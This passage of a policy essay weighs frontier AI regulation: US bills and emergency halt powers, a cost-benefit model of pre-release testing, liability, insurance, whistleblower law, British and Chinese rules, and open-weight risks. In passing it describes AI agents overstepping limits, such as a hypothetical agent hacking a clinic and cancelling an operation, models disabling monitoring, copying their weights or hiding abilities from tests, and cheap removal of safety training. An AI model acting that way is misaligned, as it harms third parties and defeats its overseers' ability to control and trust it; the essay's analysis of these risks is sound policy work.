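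FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. The July version covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If officials can block models without a binding standard, they must argue afresh about danger each time, and a developer can't know beforehand what they will object to.

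SAFE's timetable is a problem because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the standards would take effect around September 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt models without the standards or embedded testers that are supposed to guide the decision, which is close to what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Congress could avoid this by writing the criteria for emergency orders into the statute.

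*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and "due process", but doesn't specify which court would hear an appeal or how quickly. An appeal that takes a year is of little use to a company that earns most of its money from a model in a few months.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with emergencies. Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to be able to shut their models down, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in certain emergencies. Requiring companies to be able to shut models down is as important as giving the department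 power to order it, since OpenAI's own kill switch failed in September. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not count this bill among the three serious ones.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Congress could also require tests without giving anyone a veto over releases. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as mandatory for developers above a compute threshold. Developers could not deploy a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would use the results to recommend standards and licensing rules. Lawmakers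 would learn what the tests could do before deciding what should happen when a model failed, but until then a developer that complied might be able to release a model that did badly.

### What should trigger an emergency order

Jacobs wants emergency powers for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Lieu's bill would cover systems that officials deem capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's standard is much broader if officials can rely on it alone, because a model can be capable of great harm and still be reasonably safe with good filters.

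Anthropic has suggested narrower grounds for blocking a model, in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the power, since it lost two models for 18 days to an improvised order, but under its draft developers would know what officials must show to block a model.

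A requirement that danger be "imminent" works poorly for biological risks. If the imagined company planned to publish its weights on Friday, the people who might misuse them would still need equipment, materials and perhaps months of work, so a court could decide that the danger was not imminent. Yet no order could prevent the harm once the weights were published. A better criterion would be whether officials could still prevent the harm if they acted later. That would permit an early order against an open-weight release but require more evidence for an order against a model offered through a website that the company can close at any time.

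### A worked example of testing before release

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000 if its developer released it. A test costs 1 and catches 80% of dangerous models. It also wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, at a cost of 5 each. Each model has a 2% chance of being dangerous.

Among 1,000 models, the test would then give these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
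|---|---|---|
| The test blocks the model | 16 | 98 |
| The test clears the model | 4 | 882 |

Without a test, the expected loss per model is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. With a test, it is about 5.5: 1 for the test itself, 4 for the dangerous models it misses (0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000) and 0.49 for the safe models it blocks (0.98 × 0.1 × 5). The test therefore reduces the expected loss by about 14.5 per model.

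If the chance of danger is p, the expected loss is 1,000p without the test and 1.5 + 199.5p with it. The two are equal when p is about 0.19%, and below that the test increases the expected loss.

Even a test that does more good than harm will usually look wrong when it blocks a model. Of the 114 models it blocks, only 16 are dangerous, so six out of seven companies with a blocked model could truthfully complain that theirs was safe. An agency would need strong political protection even if it followed the arithmetic perfectly.

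In the example, blocking every model without testing would cost 0.98 × 5 = 4.9, slightly less than testing, because a wrongful block costs only 5. That figure is plausible for a short delay but not for a ban. At a 2% chance of danger, testing is the best of the three policies if a wrongful block costs between about 6 and 153. Above 153, releasing everything untested is better. If one unit is $1 million, a permanent ban on a safe model that cost several hundred million dollars to develop would be well outside that range. A failed test should therefore lead to repairs and a second test.

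Nobody knows most of these inputs. The cost of a test is the easiest to find. A company can estimate what a delay would cost it, though it has a reason to exaggerate. For catastrophic harm, both the chance that a model is dangerous and the size of the loss are largely guesswork. If the disaster were a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the test would be worth its cost even if only one model in five million was dangerous, but the same figures would justify banning nearly everything. Anyone who uses such a calculation to defend a policy ought to show how the result changes with the guesses.

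The catch rate may be the hardest input to measure. To learn that a test catches 80% of dangerous models, researchers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous. They could build substitutes, for instance by secretly training a harmful ability into some models and seeing whether testers found it, but a model that hid its abilities on its own might behave differently. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depend on methods that "do not yet exist". If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, the expected loss would be about 17.5. The test would still be worth running, but only barely, unless companies took a clean result as permission to drop other precautions.

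### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Supporters of prior approval often point to medicines, where companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it. The history of US drug regulation is more useful than the general comparison because the country has tried two different defaults.

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate. She declared the application incomplete and kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The next year Congress changed the law, and companies have since needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

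Kelsey's success gives some support to both systems. A hold was enough to stop thalidomide, but only because one stubborn reviewer found a way to keep extending it, and few people would want to rely on a reviewer's stubbornness for a frontier model.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Kelsey's doubts were confirmed because people in other countries had already taken the drug. An AI regulator can't expect another country to discover a catastrophe first, and if one did, the harm might spread. Drug companies also run trials in which some patients get the drug and others don't. No similar trial could show how often a model will help to start an epidemic, because attackers look for ways around its safeguards.

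Approval also takes time. The FDA aims to decide on most ordinary new drug applications in about ten months, by which point a frontier model would have several successors. American law can restore up to five years of a drug's patent to make up for time lost in trials and review, so a drug company recovers some of what it loses, while an AI company recovers nothing.

The FDA's way of overseeing drug trials would transfer well to AI. The agency mostly leaves companies to run and pay for the trials, while it sets the requirements, checks the data and inspects the sites. An AI agency short of testers could work the same way.

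Drug regulation also shows how officials' incentives can distort decisions. Deaths from a drug that the FDA should have refused get much more publicity than deaths among patients waiting for a good one. Economists have long argued that this makes the agency too cautious. An AI regulator might be too permissive in a country whose president worries about losing to China, and it could become too cautious after one frightening incident.

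### Safeguards against delay, favouritism and abuse

ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected to an early version of SB 1047 that would have made data centres monitor their customers and be ready to shut models down quickly. ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology rules, called the result "a series of kill switches" and expected it to seriously hinder AI development in California. A power to halt models causes no delay unless it is used, so the objection is stronger against approval requirements than against halt powers.

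How long an approval system delays models depends largely on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. With the example's numbers, an untested model should keep waiting if its chance of being dangerous is above about 0.5%, and otherwise its developer should be free to release it. Legislators can't assign a probability to each model, but they can approximate this rule using companies' own tests. If those tests had found an ability on a published list, the model would stay off the market until the agency decided. Developers could release any other model after, say, 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and could start its review during post-training so that much of it was done before the model was ready.

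To stop companies from avoiding the tests or hiding the results, governments would need to have outside testers repeat some of the tests and set the penalty for cheating higher than the value of an early release.

It is also fair to worry that licensing would entrench incumbents. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and a leading company may welcome a requirement that it has the lawyers to meet. Regulators could offer a faster route to start-ups whose models do nothing new. The United States lets companies sell many medical devices without full approval if the devices are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A similar rule for AI would let a newcomer release a model no more dangerous than one already available, with safeguards at least as good. The drawback is that small differences can add up over a series of "equivalent" products.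 The medical device route admitted an all-metal hip joint that its maker had to recall in 2010. An AI agency should therefore compare each model with a fixed standard instead of with the most recently approved model.

The threat of political abuse is harder to address, partly because all three bills would give the main powers to a department whose head the president can fire. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at that department's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against agencies that had revealed little about how they test frontier models. Critics allege that the secrecy could hide corruption or political manipulation of AI. The allegation may be false, but outsiders can't check it without the testing criteria.

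Several requirements would make abuse harder:

- Before the secretary blocks a model, the agency's technical staff must sign a written finding that names the danger, the evidence and the published criterion that the model fails.
- The order must say what the company has to do to have it lifted.
- The agency must publish the order, with secrets removed, within a few weeks.
- An emergency order expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

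The last of these borrows from ordinary court procedure. When an American federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Under a similar rule, the government would have to persuade a court within that time that the danger was real, and it could not keep a model offline by avoiding a decision. Two weeks is short for a technical dispute, so the judge might need an expert adviser with security clearance.

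Court review mainly protects a company whose model the government has blocked. It does little to stop officials from approving a dangerous model because its maker is a friend of the administration. The company will not sue over its own approval, and a member of the public might struggle to show that the approval injured them personally, as American courts usually require. Congress would need to make the agency publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and could give state attorneys general an explicit right to challenge approvals.

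An expiry date for the whole statute is a more doubtful safeguard. It would force legislators to revisit a law they wrote while knowing little about the technology, which should reassure people who fear permanent rules. But laws can expire through neglect. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants, and the government lost its power to inspect them, although few legislators had argued that the plants no longer needed inspection. It would be safer to let individual orders expire quickly and require Congress every few years to review the statute, which would stay in force unless Congress voted to change it.

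## Liability, insurance and protection for whistleblowers

Many opponents of licensing would let companies release the models they choose and make the companies pay for any harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

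A company that must pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to prevent that damage, as long as prevention costs less. The company also has a reason to find out which precaution works best, so officials don't have to know. This makes liability attractive when governments have few testers and methods change within months.

### When an AI agent does something nobody intended

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to get him the earliest possible appointment at a clinic. The agent breaks into the clinic's booking system and cancels another patient's operation to free a slot. That patient's condition gets worse, and she sues the agent's developer. The table shows what she would have to prove under three legal rules.

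| Rule | What the patient must prove | The developer's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this failure caused her injury | It tested the model as carefully as its competitors do |
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | No such design existed, or nobody could have foreseen the risk |
| Strict liability | The model caused her injury | Something else caused it |

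A claimant would find it difficult to prove negligence, because she would have to identify the missing precaution and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. Researchers often can't explain why a model acted as it did, and the AI company holds most of the evidence. The rule on defective design in the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill whose text is on Congress.wiki, presents much the same problem, except that she would not need to propose an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

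Courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI belongs in the same category. Strict liability would also influence a developer's decision to release a model, which negligence law mostly doesn't. A developer may take every reasonable precaution and still create a large risk by releasing the model. If it must pay for the harm even when it was careful, it has to consider whether the release is worth that risk.

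The drawback is that a developer might withhold a useful model, because it would pay for all the harm while its customers enjoyed much of the benefit. Dean Ball objects to making developers pay for customers' crimes, since nobody sues the phone company over telephone fraud. His objection is weak in the clinic case, where the customer did not ask for anything wrong.

The patient could try suing the customer instead. Employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would extend this rule to people who use AI agents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and current law gives an AI agent no duties to breach. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the main American hacking law requires proof of intent.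 Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law could hold nobody responsible.

Paul Ohm of Georgetown University is more confident in existing law. He told senators that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he too asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

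### Proposals to settle who pays

Politicians and campaigners have proposed four quite different answers:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Before introducing the bill, Hawley had described it as covering "reckless" design, which is harder to prove.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.
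- The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this "ambitious".
- The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict rules on AI, has written a model state law that would impose strict liability for large disasters, such as one that injures 500 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

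The SAFE clause fits the clinic case well, because the patient is a third party and nobody intended the break-in. It would do less about biological weapons, because a model that helps a terrorist make a virus is doing what its user asked, and a court might not count that help as an unintended action. The clause would also be much weaker if developers could escape liability by proving they had been careful, since the case would become another argument about precautions.

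Trahan's rule would probably help the patient most. The Future of Life Institute's rule would not cover her, but it has useful provisions for larger cases. For example, victims could sue up to six years after discovering an injury, and a developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay the damages it owes.

OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) explains the general case for rewarding companies with immunity, which is that they may be more open if disclosure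 can't be used against them in court. That is a reasonable argument for protecting reports of near misses, but a poor one for excusing carelessness that kills 100 people, especially if the published reports need not meet any standard.

### Harm that exceeds what the company can pay

Even the strictest liability can't make a company lose more than it is worth. If a model has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $50 billion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $10 billion. A precaution that removed the danger for $20 billion would be well worth it for society, but the shareholders would lose $10 billion by paying for it.

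In practice the incentive would be even weaker. If the victims had only a 20% chance of proving that the model caused the disaster, the company's expected loss would fall to $2 billion. If the company also expected to pay ten years later and discounted future costs at 10% a year, that loss would be equivalent to about $770 million today ($2 billion / 1.1^10), which is less than 2% of the expected harm.

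It could be very hard to prove that an AI model enabled a biological attack. Investigators would have to find out who released the pathogen, establish that the attackers had used a particular model, and show that they would have failed without it. The attackers might have used several models, or run one on their own computer without keeping records.

Liability might also fail to compensate victims fully, because much of an AI company's market value consists of expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out in a day. Shareholders might lose the full $1 trillion while victims collected a small fraction of it. A severe enough catastrophe could also leave no functioning court, or kill everyone who could sue.

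Liability still works well for harms that a company can pay for. Fear of $500 million lawsuits could lead a developer to fix monitoring that would also help prevent something much worse. But the developer would stop spending once the risk of lawsuits no longer justified the cost.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's framework includes liability insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a notice of his February talk at Harvard (2026). Insurance makes a company pay every year for the risk of a future lawsuit. Because the insurer might have to pay claims, it also has a reason to inspect the company and charge less for better safeguards.

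Mandatory insurance would make the most difference to small developers. A start-up worth $100 million that has distilled a dangerous model has little to lose in court, but it could not release the model if the law required $10 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it. A $10 billion policy would barely change the incentives of a company worth $1 trillion, which could already lose a hundred times as much. If the premium did not depend on the company's precautions, the policy could make it less careful.

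Insurers are cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. Some specialist insurers cover narrower failures, such as a policyholder's chatbot giving clients wrong answers that prove expensive. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.006% of a $5 trillion loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025 to cover every kind of risk.

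American nuclear law offers a partial model. Each plant operator must buy $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. A similar fund would give frontier developers a reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for a competitor's accident. However, the law also caps the industry's liability at that total, and a similar cap would leave AI companies with little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters.

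### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, so he would add punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when a company causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse.

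Suppose each release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, of which the company could pay only $1 trillion. The expected harm it couldn't pay for is $400 million per release (one in 10,000 times $4 trillion), and no lawsuit after the disaster could make the company bear that cost. If one release in five causes a small accident of a related kind, a court would add $2 billion to the damages each time, so the company would pay an average of $400 million extra per release.

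American courts could not easily do this today. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the accident did $10 million of damage, that limit would rule out most awards above about $90 million. A legislature might get around this by creating a fine, but someone would still have to estimate the one-in-10,000 figure, and judging by the earlier attempts to quantify AI risk, the estimate would probably be mostly guesswork.

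A company might also learn to avoid small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one. For example, it could train its agents never to touch hospital computers but do nothing about their tendency to disable monitoring. Weil accepts this criticism in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would reserve the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is right in principle, but a jury would have to settle a question on which AI researchers disagree.

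Some near misses cause no compensable damage. If an engineer catches a model copying its weights to another server, nobody has a loss to sue over, so this kind of event needs a reporting duty instead.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the problem, but his critics have the better argument about catastrophes. Much of liability's appeal was that nobody would have to judge the danger before a disaster, yet each of his proposals for making liability work for catastrophes requires an insurer, a jury or a legislature to do so.

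### Why safety rules depend on insiders

Lawsuits and regulation depend on facts that companies can keep secret. If Anthropic had not disclosed its models' intrusions, for example, probably only an employee could have told the affected organisations.

Employees have good reasons not to speak out about safety concerns. In 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing valuable shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

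The table compares three sets of protections. The American bill is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, suppliers and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
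| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases, such as imminent danger | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or managers |

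The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would also protect employees who blow the whistle, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The tester who got past the imagined company's virology filters could safely report this to California's attorney general, but the attorney general would have no obvious grounds to sue if the company had followed its weak plan. The same report to the EU's AI Office could lead to an investigation.

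SB 53 leaves out many people who might know about such a danger. It would not cover a contractor who tested the filters or an engineer on the sales team who came across the results. Another California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but it would not help the engineer if the release was dangerous but legal. METR's staff inside Anthropic are not Anthropic's employees, so SB 53 doesn't protect them either.

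The EU protects a wider range of people but covers fewer concerns. Since August 2026 its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. A worker who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection, and the act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. An employee in San Francisco would also find it hard to enforce European rules against an American employer.

Grassley's bill would fill most of these gaps, since it covers contractors and reports of dangers even when no law is broken. It would not protect someone who went to a newspaper after officials ignored a warning. The European rules can protect such a person if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months. A model could be released before then, though the exception for imminent danger could protect someone who goes public sooner.

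Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people whose shares are worth millions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same scheme would do little under SB 53. The law's highest penalty is $1 million per violation, so the reward would be at most $300,000, which is less than many frontier researchers earn in a year.

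## Foreign developers, open-weight models and international agreement

Fines, halt orders and whistleblower protections work best when the developer is in the country that passes the law, but most countries have no frontier developer. Britain is a useful test of what such a country can do. Its government worries about AI and has a respected testing body, but the country depends mostly on foreign models. Although Google DeepMind is based in London, its parent company is American. Most of its competitors are American, and the rest are mainly Chinese.

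### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The second column of the table, which is not the committee's, covers what Britain could do alone about a developer based abroad.

| Gap | What Britain could do alone |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Write one |
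| No legal power to get access to models | Make access a condition of selling in Britain |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Make an audit a condition of sale, or accept a foreign one |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Little, unless the work happens in Britain |
| No duty to show safety before release | Make the evidence a condition of sale |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Require reports from any company that sells in Britain |
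| No power to restrict or halt a model | Stop sales and hosting in Britain |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Regulate British hosts and businesses, but not publication abroad |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Let victims sue in Britain, though collecting the money may be hard |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protect people who work in Britain |

Britain could therefore do something about every gap, mostly through conditions of sale. It could do least about internal use, which matters most for loss of control, and irreversible release, which matters most for biological weapons.

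The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation. Criminal law can punish a fraudster in Leeds but does nothing to a developer in California. A duty to prevent harm could apply to that developer through its British sales.

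### The government's reply

Ministers accept much of this criticism. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

Narayan, the AI minister, did not want a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad and used in Britain.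 When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces four principles for AI that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out on 30 November. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check whether developers manage the risks well, perhaps from inside the labs. AI should be used for good, which Burnham took to include keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

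Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He warned the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that reducing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), though nobody on the committee had claimed that it was. Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

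The government is less opposed to legal powers than Reynolds's remarks suggest. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Its scope will depend on later regulations, but if ministers think Britain can inspect foreign companies, they can't easily argue that it has no one to regulate.

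### Whether a law would cost Britain access

Market access gives Britain some leverage. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, 4% of it in Britain. Leaving would cost it $2 billion a year, so it would be unlikely to leave to avoid a $3 million test. But it might delay its British launches, or leave if it feared that 50 other countries would each demand a different test. The European Union is harder to leave because it has more than six times Britain's population.

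European experience suggests that delays are common and departures rare:

- In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls and age checks.
- In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about data protection law.
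- In December 2024 OpenAI launched its video generator Sora without the EU or Britain, although Britain had no AI law. Both got it at the end of February 2025.
- In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as elsewhere, five days after the AI Act's duties for the most capable models took effect.

Reynolds's fear is therefore reasonable if he means delays of weeks or months for some products, but much less justified if he means that Britain would lose frontier models altogether. The European evidence is limited because the Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, and stricter enforcement may change their behaviour.

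Some developers now ask for the kind of duty Reynolds rejects. Microsoft says governments should require testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI asks governments to enact safety and security requirements in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Companies may prefer the general idea to the eventual bill, but it would be awkward for them to leave a country for following their advice.

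Avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee access either. British users lost Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using them. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written from an Indian perspective, treats such US controls as a reason for other countries to worry about AI sovereignty.

A more serious version of Reynolds's argument concerns AISI. Constantin relays a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. A company that now shares a model voluntarily, weeks before release, might wait until the law required it. AISI would then have less time to find dangers, and Britain would be worse off even if every product still went on sale. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting AISI keep testing under confidential agreements and giving a separate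 regulator the power to demand access only when a company refuses.

### Whether regulation hands the lead to China

Reynolds also said that much of the AI race is a contest between the United States and China. American opponents of regulation turn this into an argument with four premises:

1. A safety law would noticeably slow American developers.
2. It would not slow Chinese developers as much.
3. The difference would be large enough to cost the United States its lead.
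4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the law prevents.

The first depends on what the law requires. Reporting an intrusion takes a few people a few days, but a long halt to training would slow a company considerably.

The second is partly true, since an American law would not bind a lab in Hangzhou. But Chinese developers learn from American models, including by distillation, so delaying American releases would also slow them a little. Chinese developers are also short of chips. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

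Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December. If the lead is seven months and a law requires a four-week test before each release, American developers who continue their research during the tests would release their products a month late, and the lead would fall to about six months. It wouldn't keep falling, because the next model would also be one month late, not two. But if developers had to stop all training during each test and released a model every two months, they would lose 24 weeks of training a year, which is most of the lead. The argument that regulation would let China catch up is therefore a weak objection to testing before release, but a much stronger one to a long pause that binds only one country.

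The fourth premise is a judgement about values and probabilities. People who fear Chinese military power have good reason to want an American lead. But that lead would do them little good if an American company lost control of its model, or if Chinese spies stole the weights. A law requiring developers to protect their weights would help preserve the lead.

### What China requires of its own developers

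China's 2023 measures require a security assessment for some public AI services, which in practice resembles prior approval. The technical requirements published in 2024 list 31 risks to check for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination and privacy, but do not require a company to find out whether its model helps novices make a virus. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so China has the same gap on internal use as the West.

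China's voluntary documents come closer to addressing frontier safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and form safety teams. A government-backed framework from September 2025 covers loss of control over AI and AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has said AI will "always remain under human control". His foreign ministry, however, dismissed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive as "fearmongering".

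China might also tighten its control of AI exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. But technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

China therefore has AI rules, but few binding ones on catastrophic risk. Those few matter abroad because Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights. If these models remain about seven months behind American ones, a dangerous ability that an American company restricts with filters today could be available to download next summer. In that case, a law that covered only American companies would delay the risk, and governments would have to use that time well.

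### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people had already made. A developer that later finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

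Removing the safeguards is also cheap. In 2023, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five common safeguards. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict who gets access, and test it before deciding how to release it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use or restrict access, and users can train away the refusals, so only the data filtering and the pre-release testing remain.

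Filtering training data is the more promising of the two for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology before training a set of small models. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge from up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with ordinary safety training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a filtered model connected to a search engine might find much of what it had never learned. Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because the knowledge needed for hacking also makes a model good at programming.

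### Measures that could still work

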